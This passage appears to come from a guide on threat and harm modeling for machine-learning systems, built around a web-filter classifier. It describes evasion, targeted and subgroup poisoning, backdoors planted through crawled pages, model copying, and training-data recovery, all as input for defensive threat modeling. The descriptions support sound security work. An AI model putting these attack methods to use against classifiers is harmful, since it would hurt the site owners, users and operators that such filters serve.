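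The case also shows a weakness in Galinkin's schedule. His harm modeling starts after the design review, when the team has probably chosen its target and may already be training on it, so the design review would have to catch the mistake. Galinkin tells reviewers to make the system's intent clear and to examine "proxy features", inputs that stand in for data the team can't get. But he gives no sample question about whether the model's output is a stand-in for something else.

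A team can easily add that question. It should write down what it wants to know, what the model will predict instead, and for which people the two are likely to differ. The team in the table wants to know whether a page is malicious, but its model predicts whether users would report it. The two differ when a harmless page makes people angry.

### Whether early fixes are cheaper

Teams often hear that they should do threat modeling early because early fixes save money. Microsoft's guidance says that adding security during design is "much cheaper and less risky" than adding it afterwards, but gives no figures. The idea goes back to the 1970s. By one account of the early data, a mistake in the requirements costs five times as much to fix during design as it would straight away, ten times as much during coding, and fifty times as much during testing.

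In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that software issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. They traced nearly every citation they found to a 1981 textbook by the software engineer Barry Boehm or to related work. One later report listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples.

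They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, and had recorded when each defect entered the product and when somebody removed it. Menzies and colleagues calculated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with. The medians, in minutes, were:

| Defect introduced in | Removed in a review at the same stage | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
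|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of the later figures are somewhat higher, but none is close to fifty times higher. Fix times also varied so much that the differences between the stages in this table were not statistically significant. The only significant increase in the study was for defects introduced during planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, when developers test small pieces of the program separately.

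These results are good evidence against a universal law, but they don't show that delay is harmless. Half the projects had six people or fewer and lasted 61 days or less. All the projects used the same management method, which trains developers to review their own work and find defects early. About a quarter of the defects were simple documentation changes, and the analysis didn't account for severity.

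The data also don't cover fixes after delivery, when the increase may be largest. At an earlier workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, after delivery as early on, though they didn't provide the raw data. Menzies and colleagues accept that a bad early decision about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change. Choosing what a classifier predicts seems more like that kind of decision than like the average coding mistake.

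Developers' time is also a poor measure of the consequences of a late fix when the system harms people, because it leaves out the patients who missed extra care and the shops that lost customers. Galinkin's two reasons for early precautions, less harm and less downtime, still hold even if the programming takes just as long before launch as after it. A manager who approves threat modeling because of the fifty-fold figure may well be disappointed by the savings. The harm it might prevent is a better justification, although Scandariato and colleagues found that people using STRIDE overlook many threats.

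### When to reopen the threat model

A threat model describes a system at one moment, and AI systems change quickly. Microsoft gave this as one reason for extending its Secure Development Lifecycle (SDL) in February 2026, in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*. According to Microsoft, model updates, new tools and changes in AI agents' behavior now outpace traditional reviews and leave less time for testing. Galinkin drew on an earlier account of the SDL for his cycle.

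The revision covers six areas: threat modeling for AI, observing what a system does in operation, protecting sensitive data in its memory, controlling agents' identities and permissions, releasing and managing models, and shutting a system down safely. Microsoft wants faster feedback, including data from running systems, and says that security should be a way of working rather than a checklist. That is sensible, but the announcement doesn't specify how often a team should redo its threat model or what should prompt it to. It is also mainly about security, so a team that followed it might still never discuss wrongful blocks.

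At least four kinds of event should prompt the team to go back to its threat model:

- A new model version. The operator may keep the threshold at 0.9, but a new classifier can give different scores to the same pages, so the old threshold may block a different number of honest shops.
- New data. This includes both new training data and drift. If honest shops start using a checkout program that scammers have used for years, wrongful blocks will rise even though nobody has touched the filter.
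- A new use. An employer may start using the log of blocked pages to discipline staff. A false positive could then cost an employee a job, when before it cost them access to a page.
- An incident, including one in somebody else's system. If another company's filter blocks an entire language, the team should check whether its own could do the same.

Some events require repeating only part of the work. If the operator retrains the classifier every month, it can check the main error rates each time and return to the threat model when an error rate or the data source changes. A new use may affect different people, so the team needs to redo the list of those affected.

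### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and review it regularly. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. After release, the provider must use its monitoring data to look for further risks.

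None of this requires an attacker, so a wrongful decision made without bad intent is clearly included. But the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Article 9 also requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds, then test the system against them before release. This is stricter than anything in Galinkin's cycle. A team that chooses its thresholds after testing can easily persuade itself that whatever error rate it found is acceptable.

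The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

One of its rules covers a harm that can occur without an attacker. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if the web filter's operator used the filter's own blocks as training examples of malicious pages, each wrongful block would train the classifier to make more of them.

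The high-risk requirements in both articles have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. An ordinary web filter probably won't count as high-risk.

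Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. While the amendment was being negotiated, Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, warned that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*), but the final text kept the exemption.

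The exemption could discourage the kind of repair that the health-care algorithm needed. Suppose a company discovers in 2028 that its older hiring software has been predicting the wrong thing. The company could leave the software alone and stay exempt. Fixing it would require changing what the model predicts and retraining it, which might well count as a significant change of design and bring the software under the Act.

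## Listing attacks on the system and attacks on users through it

The team needs a fuller data-flow diagram before it can list the attacks on the web filter. The filter has a live half, which handles users' requests, and a training half, which produces the classifier.

In the live half, a user asks for a page, and a gateway program fetches it from the website and passes it to a scoring service, which runs the classifier. The classifier is a model file, a large collection of numbers that the scoring service loads when it starts. The scoring service sends the page's score to a blocking program, which compares the score with the threshold in the settings. The blocking program then shows the user either the page or the notice and records the visit in the log. The employer's administrators can read the log and change the settings.

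In the training half, an outside company supplies a daily list of known scam addresses. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, downloads the pages at those addresses and a sample of popular honest ones. Contractors label some of the pages as malicious or harmless, and users send in reports. All of this goes into the training data. Once a month, a training program reads the data and writes a new model file.

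Trust boundaries cross the diagram in five places:

- Between the websites and the filter. Whoever writes a page decides what the gateway receives, and also what the crawler receives.
- Between the users and the filter. Users send requests to the gateway and reports to the training data.
- Between the training data and the people who supply addresses and labels. The operator can't check every address on the list or every label.
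- Between the administrators and the filter. An employer's staff should be able to change their own settings, but not the model file or another employer's log.
- Between the training half and the live half. The model file crosses this boundary every month, and anyone who can replace it controls every decision the filter makes.

The diagram has about thirty elements, including the arrows. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150, so this one is on the small side.

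A team can also write the diagram out as a list. For each arrow, *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) records the data's source, destination, type and sensitivity, and the stage of the system's life they belong to. The entry for users' reports would show that a web address travels from an employee to the training data during data collection, and that it is sensitive because it reveals what the employee was trying to read.

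### Why the training data are in scope

Marshall and colleagues tell engineers to include the training data and the machines that store it as part of the product. Engineers may otherwise consider only the program that runs on the customer's network and assume that training is someone else's responsibility. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains why training data matters. In ordinary software a developer writes the rules, but in machine learning the training process infers them from data, so someone who alters the data can alter the rules without changing any code.

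Marshall and colleagues want teams to assume that their data and its supplier are already compromised, and to ask how they would notice. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the figures, but the company has no reason to suspect anything because it trusts the source. The filter's supplier of scam addresses could be compromised in the same way. Encrypting the connection to the supplier wouldn't help if the list was already wrong when the supplier sent it.

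In 2019 they called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many teams relied on public datasets that nobody vetted. Documented cases are still few. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. They describe three real cases:

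- Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family of ransomware.

In all three, the operator kept updating its model with material from outsiders. The web filter's operator does the same every month.

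Training data stays in scope even when a team buys a ready-made model. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) advises teams to include data collection in their system diagram even when a supplier did it. The team usually can't inspect how the data was collected, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest writing down what an attacker could have done to the model before it arrived. If the team assumes that an attacker could have done little, it should give its reasons, such as the supplier's reputation, records of where the data came from, or outside research on the model. None of these is strong evidence, but writing the assumption down lets colleagues challenge it.

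### Assets, attackers or the diagram

Threat modelers disagree about where to start looking for attacks. They can start from assets (the things worth protecting), the people who might attack, or the diagram.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets rather than attacks. Its list of common assets for AI begins with users' safety and their trust in the system, followed by the privacy of sensitive data and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions. According to Microsoft, teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, although failures there do the most lasting damage. Such assets are easy to overlook when working from a diagram. The filter's diagram has no box for users' trust in the notice, but if the filter wrongly blocks enough pages, users will learn to ignore the notice even when it is right.

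Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, also start from assets, but theirs are technical. They list eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, training settings, the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results of those tests. As an example of the last type, the filter's engineers presumably keep a report on the kinds of scam page that the classifier misses, which a scammer would find very useful. The report isn't on the diagram above, so a team that only followed the arrows would overlook it.

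Shostack has argued for years against starting a threat model from assets. *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (Shostack, 2014) uses the example of a bank, where the obvious asset is money. Money moves only in the general ledger, the bank's central record of accounts, but nearly every system the bank runs has some access to the ledger, and even the programs that calculate taxes can often move money. A team that traces every route to the money ends up with a model of the software, and takes longer to make it because it needs extra people to explain the business processes. Even then, a list of assets doesn't show what could go wrong with them.

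People also disagree about what counts as an asset. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* defines digital assets as things an attacker wants to read, tamper with, or deny you the use of, and warns against treating every element of the diagram as one. That older definition fits a password file but not users' trust or safety. Microsoft's newer list can prompt a team to think about harm to people only because it uses "asset" more loosely.

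This looseness can make a threat model hard to use. Shostack gives a recent example in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, in which a chatbot wrote a threat model for a small web program, beginning with "Assets at risk" and "Likely attackers". Shostack calls it a bad threat model that is credible enough to convince a non-expert. The list of assets mixed things an attacker might want with ways of attacking and consequences of an attack. A developer would have trouble acting on such a list or working out what was missing from it.

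Starting from attackers helps a team find motives. Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want, and how the system could help them. For the filter, adversaries include scammers who want their pages to open, shop owners who want a rival's page blocked, students who want to cause trouble, and competitors who want a free classifier. A team that starts from the diagram may list a false report as a possibility without realizing that anyone has a reason to send one.

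But attackers are hard to predict. Shostack points out that their resources and motives are especially difficult to estimate for widely distributed software, because different customers face different attackers. An attacker who threatens a bank may have no interest in a primary school that uses the same filter. Microsoft also advised its engineers to "think like an attacker", which Shostack compares to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. The advice meant nothing to many of the engineers, and some of them were reluctant to admit it.

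A team can work out what access each person on the diagram has more easily than it can judge their character. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker controls training data, labels, the model, its source code or its inputs, or can only submit queries and see the answers. The filter's contractors control labels. Its users control some training data and can submit queries. A website's owner controls inputs and, if the crawler visits the site, training data too.

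Shostack prefers to start from the software because developers know it best. A diagram of the software also gives them a finite set of things to examine, so they can tell when they have finished. But they will miss anything left out of the diagram, and it doesn't show which of forty problems would hurt someone.

In practice the methods overlap more than their advocates suggest. Von der Assen and colleagues call their method asset-centric, but its users first draw the architecture, and a program then identifies the assets in the drawing. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell defenders to add assets to their existing threat models. Shostack accepts that assets help connect a threat to a business loss, and he answers his own question by saying that it depends who you are. Gunnar Peterson, a reviewer of his book, had argued that assets work better at banks and health-care companies, where more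 employees can discuss accounts and confidential records than can discuss software.

The team building the web filter knows its software, so it should start from the diagram, then use lists of assets and attackers to look for gaps. An employer that buys the filter can't see most of the diagram, so it would do better to start from what it stands to lose, such as the privacy of its staff's browsing.

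### Walking the diagram with STRIDE

Going around the diagram with STRIDE, the team finds many threats that would apply to almost any online service:

- One person could open several accounts and send reports as if they came from a crowd, which is spoofing. If the operator doesn't store the sender's account with each report, that person can also deny having sent them, which is repudiation.
- Someone could pose as the data supplier, or tamper with the list of scam addresses on its way to the operator.
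- An intruder could replace the model file, which is tampering, or copy it, which is information disclosure.
- Someone could overload the scoring service, which is denial of service. The gateway then receives no scores and has to open every page or none. If it opens every page, an overload lets scams through. If it opens none, a school loses the internet.
- A teacher's account that should only be able to read the log might also be able to change the threshold, which is elevation of privilege.
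- The log shows every page that each employee tried to open. If it leaks, the employees may suffer more than the operator does.

The team should take its time listing attacks on the software underneath a model before moving on to more exotic ones. Marshall and colleagues warned that attackers still found it easier to break into this software than to attack the model itself.

STRIDE is less helpful when a scammer writes a page that scores 0.3, because nobody has impersonated anyone or altered the operator's files, and every component is working normally. Marshall and colleagues looked for a traditional counterpart to each attack on a model. They compared this one to elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. For copying a model, they suggested two counterparts, followed by a question mark. These comparisons may help a security engineer understand an attack,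 but a team is unlikely to discover the scammer's page by asking who could gain extra privileges. STRIDE's six categories reflect the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and Shostack expected other organizations to extend or replace them.

### Attacks on the classifier

Five kinds of attack on machine learning need their own place on the list.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model mislabels it. A scammer who evades the filter gets a malicious page to score below the threshold, so it opens for users as if it were safe. Academic work on evasion often involves calculated changes too small for a person to notice, but real attackers may not use them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100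 that attackers had altered to evade it with simple methods such as cropping or blurring images. The study covered only these uncertain pages, so it doesn't show how many altered pages the detector confidently passed.

Attackers can also use evasion techniques to make harmless inputs look malicious, for example by getting legitimate emails labeled as spam. A variant targets the model's administrators, flooding them with false alarms that they can't tell from real ones.

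Poisoning happens during training and can corrupt the training data or the model itself. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, while targeted poisoning changes its answers for a few chosen inputs, such as a rival's shop. Indiscriminate poisoning is usually easier to detect because it lowers the model's overall accuracy. A filter that wrongly blocks one shop among millions of pages will still do well on any overall measure.

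Some attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning aimed at an entire subgroup of inputs that share some features, which could be every page in one language. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of corrupted examples required is proportional to the size of the subgroup. A small language community would therefore be easier to target than a large one, and attacking it would have less effect on the overall error rate.

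A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model learns to associate a particular pattern with one label. The attacker then adds the pattern to an input whenever they want that label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the example of a filter that screens online advertisements. The attacker needs to get the pattern into both the training data and later advertisements, so the attack fails if they can't afford the advertising space. The web filter lacks this protection because anyone can publish a page, and the owner of a page that the crawler collects has access to both the training data and the filter's inputs. A team that assigned the training data and the inputs to separate reviewers could easily miss that one person can reach both.

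The competitor who trains a copy of the classifier on its answers is carrying out model copying, or extraction. An exact copy is impossible, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but an attacker may not need one. Researchers who tested the email security product Proofpoint trained an imitation of its model and used what they learned to get past the real one. A copy lets an attacker practice in private, so the operator may see no suspicious traffic before the attack. The designers should therefore ask whether users need a page's exact score or only need to know if the filter blocked it.

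Recovery of training data means using a model to reconstruct information from its training examples. The older form, model inversion, produces a typical example of a class, such as a face resembling those in the training data. Later attacks have recovered individual records, though some assume the attacker already knows a great deal, such as all the other records. An attacker might use the filter to recover text from a private page that a user reported.

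A membership inference attack could reveal that the clinic's booking page was in the training data. It works because models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. The attacker needs a candidate record to test, but may not need inside knowledge of the model.

Marshall and colleagues list eleven threats and rate most of them as critical, important or moderate. Here are the ratings that apply to the filter:

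| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Severity in the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, attacker chooses the wrong label | Control of a page's content | Critical |
| Evasion, any wrong label will do | Control of a page's content | Important |
| Flooding staff with false alarms | Control of many pages | Important |
| Targeted poisoning | A way to add or alter training data | Critical |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | The same, often on a larger scale | Important |
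| Backdoor | Access to training data and to later inputs | Critical |
| Model copying | Many queries and their answers | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
| Recovery of training data by model inversion | Queries, or the model file | Important, or critical if the data are sensitive or personal |
| Membership inference | A candidate record and queries | None, because the list treats it as a privacy issue |

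The ratings need adjusting for a particular system. The filter has only two labels, so any wrong label is the one the attacker wanted. The distinction between the first two rows therefore disappears, and evasion should count as critical. Membership inference is a bigger problem because it has no rating, so it will end up at the bottom of any list sorted by severity. The team should rate it based on what the employee could lose.

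### What the catalogues add

Hernan and colleagues found the duplicate-sales trick only by consulting a catalog of known attacks, and AI teams can also use such a catalog. The best-known one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, from the American nonprofit MITRE. It organizes attacks by tactics (the attacker's goals at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving those goals), and includes case studies and countermeasures.

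ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, reports that there were 84 techniques by November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents, including prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction, so a team with a plain classifier can skip most of it.

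ATLAS also labels techniques by how much evidence there is for their use. "Feasible", for example, means somebody has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Readers can filter the catalogue by these labels, which makes it easier to tell laboratory results from techniques criminals already use.

The NIST catalogue is better for definitions. It sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, or come through suppliers, and it gives each kind an identifier so teams can refer to it precisely. It includes at least two attacks the 2019 list lacks. Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of reported pages that are in Arabic. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that need unusually heavy computation, so a few such pages might delay everyone else's browsing.

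The software security nonprofit OWASP maintains a third resource, the AI Exchange. Von der Assen and colleagues combined it with ATLAS and a catalogue from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Their tool reads the components on a team's diagram and retrieves the threats the catalogues associate with each. Users still have to review the results because many won't apply.

A catalogue that grows every month also creates work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that a team using ATLAS has to reexamine the product for each attack to see whether every step is possible. They propose examining the product once to record what an attacker could do to each asset, and separately recording the minimum that each attack requires. When a new attack appears, the team compares its requirements with the existing record. This should save time if the record is accurate, though the team would have to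 redo part of it whenever the system changes. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) is more favorable to the catalogue. The consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

Privacy needs a separate check. Many privacy engineers use LINDDUN, a checklist of seven kinds of privacy threat, but Savaliya and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover membership inference or model inversion. A team could complete both STRIDE and LINDDUN without considering either attack. The NIST catalogue covers both attacks, but by design it excludes failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

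### Following one user's input to another's outcome

All these lists describe what an attacker does to the system. To find harms that users do to one another, a team can apply Galinkin's question about whether users are independent to the diagram. For each arrow that brings something in from outside the operator, the team follows it to anything that other people's results depend on, then asks how those results could change and who would want them to change.

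Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say an attacker can "contribute" to an asset if they can add to it without being able to read it. They consider this ability uniquely common and devastating in AI. The filter's users contribute to the training data through the report button. Their influence usually weakens as it passes through the data and the model to the filter's blocking decisions, but it reaches more people. A single report may barely change the classifier, but every employer that uses the filter receives the same new model file.

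The table gives some results for the filter:

| What one person sends | What it reaches | What may happen to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| False reports about a page | The training data | The filter blocks an honest shop for every customer |
| A false tip to the data supplier | The supplier's list, then the training data | Several companies' filters block the shop |
| Scam text posted on a forum | A page that other people read | The filter blocks the forum |
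| Links to malicious pages | A rule that punishes repeated blocks | A classmate loses internet access |
| Hundreds of trivial complaints | The staff who review mistakes | A wrongly blocked page stays blocked for longer |

The second row describes another way for a site owner to get a competitor blocked, this time without an account with the filter. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking how you would attack your own sources of training data to harm a competitor. Suppose the supplier accepts tips from the public, and the owner of a shoe shop sends in a rival's address, which the supplier adds to the list without much checking. The filter's operator may have excellent defenses against fake accounts and false reports, but they may not catch this address because it comes from a company the operator pays. The operator should ask how the supplier verifies tips and how quickly it tells customers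 about a mistake.

Trolls can get legitimate users banned without changing the training data. Suppose a school turns on a setting that suspends anyone who tries to open five malicious pages in a day. A student disguises links to five known scam pages as homework and sends them to a classmate, who clicks on them and loses internet access. The classifier labeled all five pages correctly, so measuring its accuracy won't reveal the problem. The fault is in the suspension rule, which only works if people choose the pages they open. To find it, a team has to trace the classifier's output to everything that uses it, including features that customers can turn on later.

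Marshall and colleagues also ask how a system handles correctly formatted but obviously biased data, such as data from trolls. If fifty students report a gay support group's page as malicious, each report contains a valid address and comes from a real account, so a format check will accept them all. Looking at each report separately won't help much either, since any one could be an honest mistake. The pattern appears only when someone compares the reports.

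Information can also leak between users. Suppose the filter remembers recent scores to save time, so a page opens slightly faster if someone else at the company has visited it that day. An employee could open a page about cancer treatment or union membership and tell from the loading time whether a colleague had already visited it. The store of recent scores would look harmless on the diagram, so the team would notice the leak only by asking what one user can learn about another.

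## Listing the harms a classifier does without an attacker

The web filter can harm people even when nobody attacks it. Its data-flow diagram gives little help in finding those harms, so the team starts this second list by writing down everyone the filter affects. It then works out what each possible result would do to each of them, and checks whether some groups would be harmed more than others.

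### The people affected

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), which the company wrote for its own product teams, has prompts for ten roles. Here they are with the web filter's people filled in:

| Role | Who that is for the filter |
|---|---|
| End users | Employees and students who open pages |
| Decision subjects, whom the system evaluates or makes predictions about | Owners of the pages |
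| Oversight and control team | The employer's administrators, and the operator's staff who review reports |
| System owner or deployer | The employer or school that buys the filter |
| Builders or developers | The operator's engineers, and the contractors who label pages |
| Malicious actors | Scammers, and shop owners who want a rival blocked |
| Bystanders | A visitor on the office's guest network |
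| Associated parties | The shop's staff and suppliers, and the students' parents |
| Communities | Speakers of a language that the classifier handles badly |
| Regulators and civil society organizations | A consumer protection agency, or a free speech group |

Microsoft counts decision subjects among the people who interact with a system directly, which doesn't fit a shop owner who has never heard of the filter. But Microsoft also tells teams not to worry much about the categories, which are only meant to help them think of more people. One person can have several roles. A student is an end user when the filter checks a page, and a decision subject when the school uses the log to decide whom to punish.

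Some roles need to be split because the system may work less well for some of the people in them. Microsoft's main example is an invented hospital system that predicts how long each surgery patient will stay, so that staff can plan who gets a bed. The system's team lists emergency patients separately from scheduled ones, because the hospital may have no medical history for emergency patients and the predictions may be worse. The web filter's team could list new shops separately from established ones for the same reason.

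The hospital team also drops past patients from its list, reasoning that the finished system can't affect them even though their anonymized records trained the model. That reasoning seems hasty, because membership inference attacks target people in the training data. Similarly, the employee who reported the clinic's booking page should stay on the filter's list even after leaving the company.

### What each result does to each person

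The team next lists the filter's automatic actions. The filter blocks a page or lets it open, records the visit in the log and, in some schools, applies the five-page suspension rule.

Microsoft gives the example of a nearly identical system that scans web content and blocks suspicious websites. Microsoft names three predictable failures: false positives, false negatives and major outages. It describes how wrongful blocks and missed threats affect users and website owners, but not how an outage would affect them. It also covers only failures, although people can be harmed even when the classifier is right.

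The filter's team therefore asks about four results for each person and action: a false positive, a false negative, an outage and a correct result.

| Person | Automatic action | False positive | False negative | Outage | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Block or allow | Can't read a page needed for homework | Gives a password to a scammer, trusting that the filter checked the page | Loses the internet, or loses protection without knowing it | Avoids a scam, but can't examine one for a computer security class |
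| Student | Suspension after five blocks | Loses access over harmless pages | Keeps access and goes on opening dangerous pages | Loses access, if the rule counts pages that failed to open | Loses access after falling for five scams |
| Employee | Log entry | Looks careless or dishonest to a manager | Has no record of a warning when an infection starts on their computer | Can't show which pages they did or didn't visit | The log tells a manager that they are looking for another job |
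| Owner of an honest shop | Block or allow | Loses customers without learning why | If criminals have hacked the page, customers lose money and blame the shop | Loses visitors, if the filter blocks every page | If criminals have hacked the page, it disappears for visitors and nobody tells the owner |
| Bank that scammers imitate | Block or allow | Its customers can't reach their accounts | Its customers lose money to a fake site | Either of these | None likely |
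| Colleague on the same network | Block or allow | Waits for work that the blocked person can't finish | Catches harmful software from the first computer | The same as for the student | None likely |

Teams are most likely to skip the last column. If criminals have broken into an honest shop's website and planted harmful software, the filter is right to block the site, and the block would count as a success in an accuracy figure. But the owner still loses customers, and could repair the page within hours if somebody told them.

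The table also shows a fault that arises from the way components interact. Suppose the scoring service fails, the gateway blocks every page to be safe, and the suspension rule counts each of those as a blocked page. Most of the school would lose internet access within minutes and still be without it after the scoring service recovered.

With ten roles, three actions and four results, a complete table would have 120 entries. Most would be empty or dull, and a team can get through them quickly. But it shouldn't decide in advance which rows to leave out, because without checking each one it could easily forget that the bank also loses when a fake page opens.

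### Which groups come off worse

Microsoft asks whether the likelihood or the consequences of a failure differ for marginalized groups. A classifier trained on few Somali pages may wrongly block Somali pages more often, which is a difference in likelihood. A student with no internet at home may have pages wrongly blocked no more often than other students, but can't look them up in the evening, which is a difference in consequences. Measuring error rates for each group will reveal the first difference but not the second, so the two questions need separate answers.

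In the website-blocking example, Microsoft says false negatives could be more harmful to minors. It doesn't say whom false positives could harm more, although a wrongful block also affects people unequally. Losing a day of visitors from one employer's network would hurt a shop that opened last week more than a large retailer. If the block notice is an image with no alt text, a blind employee's screen reader can't read it aloud, and the employee won't find the report button.

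In the hospital example, comparing error rates can mislead even about how likely a harm is. Patients with low incomes may have gone home early because they couldn't afford to stay. A model trained on those records predicts short stays for similar patients, and staff then give them less time in a bed. As with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, comparing accuracy between rich and poor patients might not reveal the problem. Microsoft's fictional team also plans to compare predicted stays and bed allocation between groups, which is a better check, but somebody would still have to judge how long the patients should have stayed.

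### How a language feature turns into discrimination

Galinkin illustrates an unequal harm with EMBER, a public dataset for training programs that detect malware (harmful software). The many features EMBER records about Windows program files include the language of the computer that compiled the program (turned its source code into a file that runs). A team might notice that much of its malware was compiled on Chinese-language computers, and that the servers controlling the malware also had links to Chinese. It might conclude that Chinese is a sign of malice and restrict access to websites in Chinese. Chinese speakers would then be unable to visit legitimate pages or run legitimate software.

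A classifier could learn this from the way its training data were collected. Suppose a team gathers malware from all over the world but takes its harmless programs mostly from English-language download sites, and ends up with 1,000 programs from Chinese-language computers, of which 900 are malicious. Suppose also that only one in a thousand of the programs Chinese speakers actually run is malicious. The classifier would learn something false about Chinese software even if every label in the dataset were correct.

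Restricting websites adds another mistake, because the language settings on a malware author's computer are weak evidence about a program and much weaker evidence about a newspaper in the same language.

One of Galinkin's design review questions would have exposed the problem: what features go into the model, and could they cause trouble? The team would find language on the list of features, but an engineer might honestly answer that it improves accuracy and move on. So the team should also ask who has this feature without being malicious. That group includes every honest developer with a Chinese-language computer and everyone who uses their software. The team can then use Galinkin's question about automatic actions to help judge the damage.

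The team can check its suspicion by measuring the false positive rate on harmless Chinese programs alone, since the overall rate could hide the problem. Galinkin accepts that a team might still decide the system's benefits outweigh the risk. Having identified the harm, the team would at least know what to investigate when Chinese-speaking users complain.

### Writing a harm as a sentence

An entry such as "loses customers" is hard to act on, because it leaves out what the system was doing at the time. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* describes harms modeling, the company's exercise for anticipating how a technology could hurt people, and suggests four sentence patterns. Each names a feature, a person and a harm. Here is one worked sentence for each, lightly adapted to the filter:

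| Pattern | Worked sentence |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If an employer uses the log to trace an infection, then an employee who visited a debt advice site could experience a loss of privacy. |
| Unintended use | If a manager tries to use the log to decide whom to promote, then an employee with several wrongful blocks could experience an unfair refusal. |
| System error | If the classifier fails to work properly when it checks pages in Somali, then Somali-speaking students could experience the loss of pages they need for homework. |
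| Misuse | A shop owner could use the report button to cause a loss of customers to a rival. |

Only the misuse pattern involves an attacker. The intended-use pattern, like the "correct result" column, covers harm that occurs when everything works. The unintended-use pattern goes beyond the table, because the table starts from the actions the team designed, and other people will find their own uses for the output. In the hospital example, an insurer could refuse to pay for any days beyond the predicted stay, without breaking into anything and even if the prediction was reasonable.

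The system-error pattern is too broad for a classifier because "fails to work properly" covers a wrongful block, a missed scam and an outage, which hurt different people and need different fixes. A team should write a separate sentence for each.

### What a list of harm types adds

So far the team has relied on its own imagination for the harms themselves. Microsoft's *Types of harm* offers several dozen to choose from, under the headings of injury, denial of important services, human rights, the environment, and damage to social and democratic structures. Most come with questions and an example. Three of them would add something to the filter's table:

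- "Overreliance on safety features" concerns people who depend on a technology to keep them safe. After a year of correct blocks, an employee may stop checking web addresses, and then fall for a scam at home, where there is no filter.
- "Economic exploitation" comes with a question about the human labor behind the training data. The contractors who label pages were on the list of people, but nobody had asked what reading scams and abuse all day does to them, or what the work pays.
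- "Loss of effective remedy" covers people who can't get an explanation of a decision or contest it. Microsoft's example is somebody accused of a crime, but the shop's owner is in the same position.

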